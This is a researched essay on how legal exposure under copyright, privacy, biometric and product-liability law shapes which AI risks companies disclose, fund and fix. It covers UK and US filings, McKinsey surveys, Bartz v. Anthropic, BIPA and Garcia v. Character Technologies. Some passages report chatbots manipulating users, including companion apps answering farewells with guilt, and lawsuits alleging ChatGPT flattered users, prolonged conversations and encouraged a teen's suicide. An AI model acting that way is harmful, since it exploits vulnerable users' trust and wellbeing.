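The most detailed count that includes 2026 reports comes from the United Kingdom, where companies must also describe their main risks each year. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used an AI model to classify passages from 9,821 annual reports by 1,362 listed companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. The 2026 share was 66.4%, based on 339 reports collected by April, but companies that report early in the year may not be typical.

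| Type of AI risk | 2020 (% of reports) | 2025 (% of reports) | Early 2026 (% of reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic or competitive | 1.7 | 27.4 | 50.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.9 | 25.7 | 53.4 |
| Operational or technical | 1.6 | 24.2 | 51.6 |
| Regulatory or compliance | 1.5 | 20.5 | 46.3 |
| Reputational or ethical | 1.3 | 15.9 | 35.4 |
| Suppliers and other third parties | 0.3 | 12.2 | 32.2 |
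| Misinformation and deepfakes | 0.1 | 10.4 | 21.2 |
| Workforce | 0.3 | 8.5 | 20.6 |
| Environment | 0.0 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| National security | 0.0 | 2.7 | 3.8 |

Regulation comes fourth here, behind competition, cybersecurity and technical problems. Three subjects close to those missing from the Maastricht sample appear, though two are among the less common. These smaller figures are rough. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's risk categories had an average agreement of 0.33 with the human labels, partly because the model tended to assign more categories to each passage.

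Only 4.3% of all reports in 2025 had substantive AI risk disclosure. Jaworski and Sutton called a passage substantive if it described a specific mechanism along with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Their example is a company that sets aside £5 million to make three systems comply with the AI Act by a certain date. Most of the other reports named an area of risk, such as regulation, without explaining how the problem could arise or what the company was doing about it.

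The researchers found actual incidents of harm caused by AI in only four of the 9,821 annual reports, while about 8% of organizations in a McKinsey survey said they had had an AI-related incident. Many of those incidents were probably too small to matter to investors, but the difference suggests that annual reports are a poor guide to what goes wrong.

How lawyers draft risk factors helps explain the vague language. Shareholders increasingly sue companies for describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Gibson Dunn's *Observations and Considerations on 2025 Form 10-Ks* (2026) advises companies to state that their risk factors are opinions about the future, not factual claims about past events. SEC staff, meanwhile, want disclosures tailored to the company instead of stock phrases. Gibson Dunn has also seen companies remove or rename risk factors about environmental and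 social issues as litigation over those subjects increased. So even if managers take a risk seriously, their company may not mention it because doing so could cause legal trouble.

Disclosure rules probably affect how many companies mention AI. In 2025, 57.8% of reports from London's Main Market named AI as a risk, compared with 6.4% from AIM, which is for smaller companies and has lighter governance rules. Company size must explain some of the difference. But 36.8% of the AIM reports mentioned AI, so many of these companies wrote about the technology without calling it a risk.

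Year-to-year changes are more useful for testing the thesis because they can show what happens when the law changes. Greaves found that the number of S&P 500 companies citing risks from the AI Act rose from 21 to 67 in a year, as the Act's first obligations took effect. This is evidence that a new law gets companies' attention, although we would expect companies to mention a large new law that applied to them. The number citing AI bias also rose, from 70 to 146. Greaves published these counts in July 2025, before the EEOC's September deadline for closing its disparate-impact investigations. Repeating the count on later filings could show whether companies lost interest in bias once a federal investigation became less likely.

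### What managers worry about, and what they work on

Surveys can cover risks that would never appear in a 10-K. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organizations in December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment. When asked which risks were highly relevant to their organization, 74% named inaccuracy and 72% named cybersecurity.

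Inaccuracy came first, which fits the thesis poorly because a wrong answer from an AI system often gives nobody a legal claim, as with the invented gap in an applicant's career. Companies have other reasons to care about accuracy, since a tool that makes mistakes wastes their money and annoys their customers. Respondents may have been thinking of mistakes that do lead to lawsuits, such as wrong medical or financial advice, but the result is still some evidence that a failure can get a lot of attention without a clear legal claim if it hurts the company that uses the AI.

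McKinsey also asked which risks organizations were actively working to reduce. For almost every risk, fewer organizations were working to reduce it than considered it relevant, and the gap was especially wide for intellectual property infringement and personal privacy. People can bring strong legal claims over both, and US copyright law and some privacy laws provide for statutory damages. If a clear legal claim were enough to make companies act, these gaps should be among the narrowest.

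However, a wide gap doesn't necessarily mean that companies neglect a risk. Suppose that 60% of companies considered privacy relevant and 40% worked on it, while 10% considered job losses relevant and 5% worked on them. The gap would be four times as wide for privacy, even though eight times as many companies worked on it. The thesis predicts that companies will spend more on risks with clear claims, not that they will do everything they think they should.

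Intellectual property risk is also difficult for most companies to control. A company that buys access to a model usually had no say in what the developer trained it on. It can ask the developer to cover copyright claims, which several large AI vendors offer to do for business customers. This reduces the buyer's expected legal costs but doesn't prevent infringement, so a respondent might not count it as working on the problem. The gap for privacy is harder to excuse, because companies usually decide which personal data they put into an AI system.

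The gaps are therefore evidence against a strong version of the thesis, that legal claims reliably lead companies to act. They are compatible with a weaker version, that such claims make companies more concerned and probably lead them to spend somewhat more, but less than their concern would suggest.

In a larger survey in May and June 2026, McKinsey asked 1,719 participants from 97 countries which of 15 AI risks their organizations were working to reduce, from inaccuracy and privacy to labor displacement and environmental impact. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) classes 92 respondents as "high performers" because they saw significant value from AI and credited it with at least 5% of their organization's operating profit. These high performers were much more likely than other respondents to report work on unauthorized or unintended actions by AI and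 on attackers' use of AI to exploit technical weaknesses.

High performers also used AI agents far more widely, which is a simpler explanation than law. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the company loses money whether or not anyone sues, and a company that runs many agents has more to lose from such mistakes.

Managers can also foresee a harm without treating it as a risk to their company. The Conference Board surveyed 130 executives, mostly from US public companies, and 75% expected AI to disrupt employment on a large scale within three years. Yet S&P 500 companies rarely list job losses among the risks in their filings. Companies that replace workers with AI expect to save money, and the workers usually have no legal claim over the decision to automate. The lack of a legal claim may help explain why companies rarely list job losses, but the expected savings could explain it on their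 own.

The same executives most often named cybersecurity and data breaches as a top AI risk (58%), followed by privacy (33%). Only 27% chose legal liability, but the options overlap because data breaches are a common cause of lawsuits.

All of these surveys record what managers say about their own organizations. Many respondents to the trust survey were in charge of the work they described, which gives them a reason to make it sound thorough. McKinsey also sells advice on AI, so it benefits if companies believe they have shortcomings to fix. It reports that organizations increasingly see trustworthy AI as good for business and that the perceived influence of some regulatory frameworks has declined. If that is right, legal pressure is becoming a less important motive, but consultants and governance staff both have an interest in that conclusion.

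### Where the money goes

Figures on AI governance spending are much harder to find than lists of the AI risks that worry companies. McKinsey reports that organizations investing at least $25 million in responsible AI had more mature safeguards and were far more likely to attribute over 5% of their operating profit to AI. But organizations that can spend that much are mostly large and may already have managed technology well, so the spending may not have caused either result.

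No public source seems to divide AI governance or compliance spending by type of failure. Deloitte observed companies reporting their overall investment in AI in Fortune 500 filings. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 28% of respondents' organizations spent more than a tenth of their technology budget on AI. Neither kind of figure shows how much went to preventing leaks, bias or wrong answers.

Companies would find it difficult to break down their AI spending by risk, even if they wanted to publish the figures. An employer can use the same log of its hiring chatbot's activity to answer a privacy complaint, defend a discrimination case or find out why the chatbot scores people badly. Its accountants largely choose how much of the log's cost to assign to each risk. Some of the spending would also be in the legal department's budget or included in the price of a vendor's software. More figures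 exist on privacy budgets and staffing, but those cover much more than AI.

The filings and surveys measure attention, which may not lead to spending. Individual cases can show more about how a legal claim affects a particular decision.

### What a pirated book costs

The settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic (2025) put a price on AI developers' choice of where to get their training data. Under US copyright law, an owner who registered a work in time can claim statutory damages, normally $750 to $30,000 per work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful.

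Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. It also bought and scanned print books. Three authors sued in August 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, a defense that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He ruled that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not.

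The judge then allowed the authors to sue on behalf of other copyright owners. After removing duplicates and books whose owners had not registered them in time, the parties counted about 482,000 works. The lowest normal award for all of them would have been about $362 million, and the highest award for willful infringement about $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work, and to destroy the pirated files. Buying the same books at $20 a copy would have cost less than $10 million.

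Before the case, a developer estimating the expected legal cost of using pirated books would have had to guess most of the numbers. A lawyer can now tell an engineering team that 100,000 pirated books could cost about $300 million, and at least $75 million if the owners registered the books in time and win in court. The settlement is not a precedent, and another court could award more or less. The writers would have had much more trouble proving what they lost, since many of these copies may each have replaced at most one sale.

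Anthropic's behavior gives the thesis some support. According to the June 2025 ruling, legal concerns made the company less keen to train on pirated books. In 2024, before the authors sued, it started buying books in bulk and spent many millions of dollars on them. The legal risk changed how it acquired new books, but it kept the pirated copies.

The authors also argued that models trained on their books would flood the market with competing works. Judge Alsup rejected this argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would create more competition. Two days later, in a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed. He wrote that flooding the market could defeat a fair use defense in many cases, although the authors suing Meta had not presented enough evidence of it.

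Competition from AI could cost many authors far more than one unauthorized copy of each of their books. But under Judge Alsup's ruling, a developer can avoid liability for the copying by buying and scanning the books. It can then train its model on the same text, and the authors will face the same competition.

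## What does privacy law make companies watch?

Copyright law changed where Anthropic got its books. Privacy law has had a broader influence on how companies handle AI, because many companies already had a privacy department when they started using AI and gave that department much of the resulting work.

### How privacy teams took on AI

The most detailed figures come from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy professionals. Its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) draws on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people. The privacy department had the main responsibility for AI governance at 22% of their organizations, the same share as legal and compliance. IT came next at 17%.

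The much higher figure in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*, which reports that privacy has the main responsibility at 67% of companies, is probably a misreading of IAPP's report. Among respondents whose privacy department led AI governance, 67% were confident that their organization could comply with the EU's AI Act, compared with 52% of all respondents. The mistake is easy to make from an IAPP infographic that prints the 67% next to a description of the group and mentions the AI Act elsewhere on the page.

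Even 22% may be too high for companies in general. Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde say in *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (2025) that IAPP sent the next year's survey to its own members. A company without privacy staff is unlikely to employ an IAPP member. Ashley Casovan, who runs IAPP's AI Governance Center, acknowledged to AdExchanger that surveying privacy professionals introduces some bias.

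More privacy teams share AI governance work than lead it. Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer (2024) found in *Privacy Governance Report 2024* that 55% of privacy professionals worked in departments with some responsibility for AI governance. Their higher figure of 68% covers only people who had taken on new duties outside privacy.

IAPP's case studies describe how privacy staff at three companies became involved in AI governance. At the recruitment company Randstad, the legal and data protection department noticed in 2018 that machine learning could cause legal problems, and then involved IT. IBM put its Chief Privacy Office in charge of responsible AI and later renamed it the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. Mastercard's AI governance team grew out of the privacy and data staff who had prepared the company for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy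 law. In each case, privacy law had given the company specialists who then helped decide how it would deal with AI. Privacy law can therefore affect how a company handles AI failures that have nothing to do with privacy.

Privacy specialists often have little money for AI. Where the privacy team led AI governance, 66% of organizations had an AI governance budget below $100,000. The median privacy budget was $375,000 in 2024, unchanged from the previous two years. It was $562,500 in North America and $225,000 in Europe, even though the GDPR allows very large fines. Kanthasamy and colleagues suggest that a stronger economy and the growing number of state privacy laws may explain the higher American budgets. The North American respondents may also work for larger companies.

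In the same survey, one in five respondents said their organization had changed its approach to privacy because of a case against someone else. This is some direct evidence that lawsuits and fines steer companies, though most respondents reported no such change.

More recent surveys give conflicting evidence about whether privacy teams are growing. ISACA (2026), an association for technology auditors and security staff, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals and found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year. Half of the respondents expected their budget to fall. According to Security MEA's *AI Is Reshaping Data Privacy and Governance Priorities*, Cisco surveyed 5,200 technology and security professionals with privacy duties, and 90% of companies reported expanding their privacy programs because of AI. Both could be right if smaller teams are doing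 more work. But Cisco sells security products, and ISACA's median may have fallen partly because different people answered each year.

### The forms they brought with them

A small team that takes on AI will probably start with the procedures it already has. The most important is the data protection impact assessment. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one before an organization processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The organization must:

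- describe the processing and its purpose;
- assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate;
- assess the risks to the people whose data it uses;
- set out how it will reduce those risks.

If a high risk remains, it must consult the regulator before it begins.

Organizations based in Europe completed an average of 357 of these assessments in 2023, compared with 81 in North America, according to Kanthasamy and colleagues. Companies complete more of them where the law explicitly requires them.

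IAPP found that companies commonly assess AI by adding questions to their existing privacy forms. IBM, for example, adapted the program it had built to track privacy assessments. Legislators have also borrowed from privacy assessments. The EU's AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and lets them build on a data protection assessment that already covers the same issues. Colorado's first AI law also required impact assessments, but Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* reports that its May 2026 replacement does not.

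Companies have applied other privacy tools to AI, with mixed success. A data inventory, which lists the personal data a company holds and why, adapts easily into a list of AI systems. Consent is harder to adapt. An employer can ask applicants for permission to record their voices, but a developer that trains a model on public web pages usually has no contact with the people those pages describe.

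Deletion is harder still, because a trained model doesn't store a customer's data in a row that a company can remove, as a database does. Troester-Falk, in *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, points out that a developer may have to retrain the model or use special techniques to remove someone's data, and that many vendors can't do this at scale. A vendor might therefore sign a contract with the usual promise to delete data and be unable to do so.

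If the privacy team assessed the hiring chatbot from the earlier sections, it would ask which data the chatbot collects, whether the employer needs the recordings and how long it keeps them. A careful assessor would also ask about discrimination, since "rights and freedoms" covers more than privacy. But the four steps would not require the employer to check whether the chatbot can recognize a good candidate. Article 35 also does not require an assessment for an AI system that processes no personal data, even if the system designs parts for a bridge.

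Some companies have avoided this problem by starting from a broader list of risks. Boston Consulting Group built its own tool to cover business, technical and security risks as well as data protection. Mastercard's team prioritizes systems that could affect people, society or the company's reputation, as well as those that use personal information.

Troester-Falk argues that privacy teams should pass more of the work to others, with data scientists testing for bias and security staff testing whether attackers can manipulate a model through its inputs. In many companies, however, those teams are overloaded or don't exist, so the privacy team does it.

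### Why some products aren't sold in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act draws lawsuits because claims are easy to prove and can be worth a lot of money. *740 ILCS 14/20* lets claimants recover their legal costs on top of $1,000 or $5,000 in statutory damages. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that they don't need to show any injury beyond the violation itself. The case involved an amusement park that took a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass. Since a company usually treats all its workers or customers the same way, one lawsuit can cover thousands of people.

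In 2023 the same court decided that a company breaks the law again each time it scans the same person. The fast-food chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion for scanning the fingerprints of about 9,500 workers. The legislature responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one award of damages for repeated collection by the same method. Under that limit, White Castle's workers could have claimed at most about $47.5 million for the collection of their fingerprints, at the higher rate of $5,000 each.

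A federal appeals court ruled on April 1, 2026 that the limit also applies to cases that were pending when Illinois enacted it, as Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds that BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* reports. One claimant alleged that the railroad Union Pacific had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. Those scans could have been worth $7.5 million to him alone under the old approach, according to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*.

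Several companies have kept products or features out of Illinois. Sony does not sell its robot dog Aibo there, because the dog recognizes faces. In 2018 Google released a feature that matched users' selfies to paintings, but withheld it from Illinois and Texas. Amazon's Ring did the same in 2025 with a doorbell feature that identifies familiar visitors.

This is some of the clearest evidence that law steers which risks companies attend to. If these companies had mainly feared for their reputation, they would have had little reason to withdraw a feature in one state and sell it in the next. Texas shows that a law can have this effect without private lawsuits. Only the state's attorney general can enforce its biometric law, but penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, and Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion in 2024.

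The Illinois law can also change how a company does business nationwide. Clearview AI, which built a face recognition database from photos on the internet, settled a case under the law in 2022 by agreeing to stop selling database access to most private companies in the United States.

A company that gets proper consent can still use a face recognition system that often mistakes one person for another. The biometric law gives the company no reason to make the system more accurate.

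### When a chatbot counts as a wiretap

Claimants in California use a much older law for similar purposes, the California Invasion of Privacy Act. The state passed it in 1967 to stop people from secretly listening to phone calls, and it allows statutory damages of $5,000 per violation. A company generally isn't wiretapping when it takes part in the conversation itself. But if a customer talks to a shop's chatbot and a software vendor receives the words, the customer can argue that the vendor was listening in.

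Courts disagree about this argument. Some treat the vendor as a tool of the shop, like a tape recorder. Others ask whether the vendor could use the conversation for its own purposes. In February 2025, a federal judge took the second approach in *Ambriz v. Google*. Google's AI had assisted customer service agents on calls to companies such as Verizon. The judge let the case continue because the callers alleged that Google could use their calls to improve its own models. In August 2025, another claimant sued the transcription company Otter.ai, alleging that it recorded people in online meetings without their consent and used the recordings for training.

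Under the second approach, a vendor can reduce its legal risk by giving up the right and the ability to train on its customers' conversations. The shop can also ask for consent before the chat begins. Both steps protect customers' privacy, but neither gives the shop more reason to make sure the chatbot answers them correctly.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California has used privacy law to regulate automated decisions as well as data. New rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act took effect on January 1, 2026, according to FPF's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025), though companies have until January 1, 2027 to meet the main duties on automated decisions. ZwillGen's *Where AI & Privacy Intersect* (2026) notes that Colorado and Connecticut will have their own requirements from 2027.

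The California rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or credit. As Legal 500's *AI Governance In (and Beyond) Privacy* explains, a company must tell people beforehand how the system works and what it is for. It must also answer their questions about how it used the system, and let them opt out or, in some cases, appeal to a human. Companies must also assess the risks of these systems and begin sending summaries to the state's privacy agency in April 2028.

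An employer could avoid the automated-decision duties by having a recruiter review each of the chatbot's recommendations. The review would count only if the recruiter understood the score, evaluated it independently and had the power to overrule it.

One exception goes further than most privacy law by giving an employer a legal reason to find out whether the chatbot recognizes good candidates. The employer doesn't have to offer applicants an opt-out if it uses the system only to judge their ability to do the job, and if the system works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The incentive may be weak, because applicants can't sue under these rules. Fines are up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if intentional, according to Mondaq's *New California Regulations Regarding Employer Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

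### Europe and the training of models

European regulators have also challenged how developers train their models. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about a month later, after giving people more information and a way to object to the use of their data for training, and adding an age check for Italian users.

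In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had not been open enough about it, had failed to report a data breach and had not properly checked users' ages. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026. OpenAI had made its changes long before the fine, because it had lost access to a market. A company that counted only damages and fines when estimating its expected legal costs would have missed the most effective threat, which was losing that access.

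The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, so some hallucinations may violate privacy law in Europe, though they generally would not in the United States. In 2025 a Norwegian man complained to his country's regulator that ChatGPT had falsely described him as the murderer of two of his children. The accuracy rule would not apply if the model invented a safe dose for a medicine, because that statement would not be about an identifiable person.

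### The research that privacy claims encourage

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued an opinion that a developer can treat a trained model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's personal data from it is insignificant. That gives developers a legal reason to measure how much a model has memorized.

Carlini and colleagues had already described a way to do this in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). They planted a random number in the training data and trained a model on it. They then checked how likely the model considered this number compared with all the others they could have planted. They defined a secret's exposure as

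> exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

With a billion possible numbers, a planted number that the model ranks first has an exposure of about 30, so an attacker could probably extract it. A number ranked in the middle has an exposure of 1, so the model reveals almost nothing about it.

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of deleted data from a trained model. Bourtoule and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning* (2021), proposed dividing the training data into parts, training a model on each and combining their answers. If someone asks for their data to be deleted, the developer has to retrain only the model that used it. This works less well for large language models, since splitting up the data tends to make them worse. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to edit a finished model, but it is difficult to prove that an edit has removed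 the information.

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one record in the first place. A training method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results S,

> Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases in which the guarantee fails. Developers usually achieve this privacy by limiting the influence of each training example and adding random noise. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model it had trained this way with an ε of 2. Ignoring δ, any given result of the training was at most about 7.4 times as likely with a particular passage of training text as without it. Google said the model was about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier, which is a large loss of usefulness in exchange for privacy.

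Privacy law is only part of the reason for this work. Researchers invented differential privacy in 2006 to protect people in statistical databases, long before the GDPR. But Bourtoule and colleagues cite the legal right to deletion as a reason for their research, and developers facing privacy claims can use the results.

### Two failures that privacy law can miss

All three techniques protect information in the training data, but they do much less to stop a model from inferring a private fact that nobody gave it. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues asked language models to guess personal details about Reddit users from their comments. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time. For instance, it could tell that someone who complained about waiting to make a "hook turn" probably lived in Melbourne, where drivers often have to make this unusual maneuver.

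A model with perfect differential privacy could make the same guess, because the guess relies on general knowledge about Melbourne and not on a record about the user. Unlearning wouldn't help either unless the developer removed that general knowledge.

Whether the law covers such a guess depends on where the person lives. Under the GDPR, an inference about an identifiable person is personal data, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that the stricter rules for sensitive data can apply to facts that someone could deduce from other data. California's privacy law also covers inferences that a company uses to profile a consumer. But the Illinois biometric law doesn't cover a guess that a shop makes from someone's purchases, and the federal health privacy law generally doesn't apply to shops. An American company faces much more legal risk from taking a fingerprint without consent than from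 correctly guessing that a customer is pregnant.

Manipulation is even harder to address through privacy law. A companion chatbot could get valid consent, store its conversations securely and delete them on request, and still tell a lonely user who tries to say goodbye that it will suffer if they leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that popular companion apps responded to more than a third of farewells with tactics such as guilt or the fear of missing out.

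A European regulator could argue that a manipulative companion chatbot breaks the GDPR's requirement to process data fairly, especially if it uses what it knows about a user to choose its appeals. That argument is weaker if the chatbot makes the same appeal to everyone, because the manipulation has little to do with personal data. Legal 500 describes a similar gap for deepfakes. People often make them from public data they obtained lawfully, while privacy law mainly protects data that already exists. In the United States, someone harmed by the chatbot would probably have to sue over how the company designed or advertised it, not over how it used their data.

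## What does product liability make companies fix?

Since 2024, families in the United States have sued Character.AI, OpenAI and Google over chatbots that they blame for suicides, delusions and violence. Most of these suits make product liability and negligence claims over how the companies designed their chatbots. Illinois law sets the damages for illegally collecting a voiceprint, but damages for a death have no fixed amount, so a company can't calculate the cost in advance. A jury can award millions of dollars for a death, and before trial the family's lawyers can demand the company's internal messages and test results.

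### Two tests for a bad design

A manufacturing defect is a departure from a product's design, such as a cracked weld. Copies of a program are normally identical, so lawsuits over software mostly concern defects in design or warnings.

American courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. If the hiring chatbot from the earlier sections asked a warehouse applicant to lift 120 kilograms, a jury could apply this test without an expert's help. The test is harder to apply to a chatbot that someone confides in for months, because people have few settled expectations about how safe such conversations should be.

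The *risk-utility test* compares the product with a safer alternative. Roughly, a design is defective if

> cost of the safer design + usefulness lost < harm prevented

Suppose the vendor could limit the weights its chatbot sets. The limit would cost $50,000, rule out some legitimate tests worth $20,000 to employers, and prevent ten back injuries costing $40,000 each. The design without the limit would fail because the limit would prevent $400,000 of harm at a total cost of $70,000.

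In many states the injured person has to prove that a safer design was possible. California law is more favorable to claimants, who can use either test. Once they show that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

Comparing a product with a safer version of it is harder for language models, a problem that National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) also raises. An engineer can put a guard on a saw and measure the result. But retraining a model to agree with people less often also changes its answers to millions of other questions, and the developer may be unable to show what the new version would have written to a particular user.

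A company can also be liable for *failure to warn* about a foreseeable danger that users wouldn't otherwise know about. Warnings cost little, so companies often add them first. But many courts don't accept a warning as an excuse for a danger the company could reasonably have removed by changing the design.

A defamation case shows how warnings can help protect a developer from liability. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, the judge found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care by trying to reduce hallucinations and repeatedly warning users about them. The judge refused to hold the company liable just for running a system that makes mistakes,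 because that would have amounted to strict liability.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability applies only to products, which traditionally meant physical goods, and courts have usually excluded the ideas those goods contain. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had become seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of wild mushrooms, because the information in the book was not a product. The court suggested that software that failed to work as designed might be treated differently.

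Other courts have made a similar distinction between ideas and design. The Dispatch reports that courts refused to treat the video game Mortal Kombat and the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons as products in suits over a killing and a suicide, because the claims concerned ideas in the games. More recently, courts treated the Lyft and Grindr apps as products because the alleged defects were in the apps' design.

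*Garcia v. Character Technologies* brought this question to chatbots. Character.AI is an app for talking with AI characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, used it for months and became attached to one of them before he killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. On May 21, 2025, she rejected most of their arguments:

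- **Product status.** The app was a product as far as the claims concerned defects in the app itself "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", a passage quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects.
- **Google's role.** Google could be liable as the maker of a component, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025), because Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology and helped build its models into the app.
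- **Negligence.** The defendants owed users a duty of care, so that claim could go ahead too.
- **Free speech.** The companies had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" were speech, as Futurism quotes her. She therefore declined, for the time being, to treat the output as protected by the First Amendment.
- **Emotional distress.** She dismissed a claim that the companies had inflicted emotional distress on purpose.

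None of this established that Character.AI caused Sewell's death. As Rinkerman (2026) points out in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, a judge deciding such a motion assumes that the claimant's facts are true and asks whether they would support a claim. The court had yet to decide whether the app was defective, what caused the death and whether a chatbot's output is speech.

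Judge Conway refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so the court never decided the remaining issues. The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* overstates the ruling's effect, because one trial judge's preliminary ruling doesn't bind any other court.

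Her distinction between design and expression is also hard to apply to a language model. A missing age check is clearly part of the design. A model's tendency to agree with everything a user writes is also a design choice, because it comes from how the developer trained the model, but it appears only in the model's words. If courts accept claims about features around the model more readily than claims about what it writes, companies have more reason to add age checks and parental controls than to make the model itself safer.

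Whether something counts as a product may matter less than these arguments suggest, because negligence doesn't require a product. In 2023 a California judge ruled that social media platforms were not products but let young users sue over them for negligence. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable in the first of those cases to reach a verdict. In the parallel federal litigation, claimants have challenged features such as endless scrolling and push notifications. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), the same reasoning appears in *Garcia*.

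### Section 230 and the cost of waiting to appeal

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being held liable as the publisher of content that someone else supplied. If a user posts a dangerous dare on a social network, the network can usually invoke Section 230. A chatbot company has a weaker case, because its own model writes the reply. The company could still argue that the model only rearranges what other people wrote, or that the user's prompt produced the answer.

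Character.AI relied on the First Amendment rather than Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss the case, so her ruling didn't settle whether Section 230 covers chatbots. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defenses for chatbots, but the best-known rulings concern the design of social media.

In the latest of those rulings, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026), a federal appeals court dismissed Meta's appeals on August 10 because it had no power to hear them yet. Meta had argued that Section 230 gave it immunity, and it tried to appeal as soon as a trial judge refused to dismiss some of the claims on that basis. A company in the same position may now have to hand over its documents and go through a trial before an appeals court considers its defense. That raises its defense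 costs and gives it more reason to settle, even if it would have won the appeal.

Companies that lose the early argument about immunity can still contest duty, injury and causation, and Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* advises them to do so.

### From one family to more than two dozen suits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. On August 26, his parents filed the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. They also sued for strict product liability and negligence.

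Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the family's allegation that OpenAI already used technology to block users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This allegation bears directly on the thesis that legal claims steer spending, because copyright owners can collect statutory damages, while no court had held a chatbot developer liable for a suicide when Adam was using ChatGPT.

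If the allegation is true, the thesis could explain the difference, but so could other factors. Copied text is easier to recognize than a person in danger, and abruptly ending a conversation with a suicidal person could make things worse.

In November 2025, OpenAI responded that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025). Seven more suits had been filed earlier that month. Four were over suicides, and three were brought by people who said ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) treated one of the seven, over the death of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, as a guide to the theories claimants would use. His parents blame an upgrade to the model GPT-4o for his mental illness and suicide.

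The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, grouped 12 cases for joint handling as Proceeding No. 5431. OpenAI supported the grouping, while the Raines opposed it. The claimants who requested it blame features such as ChatGPT's memory of intimate details, humanlike manner, flattery and tendency to prolong conversations. Blaming these features keeps the claims close to what *Garcia* treated as a product.

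The proceeding has grown quickly. By late July, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft faced about two dozen suits, and the claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Judge Ethan Schulman appointed a leadership team for the claimants in August. Four new suits followed on October 14, the same day eight state attorneys general filed their own, mainly over OpenAI's safety claims (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

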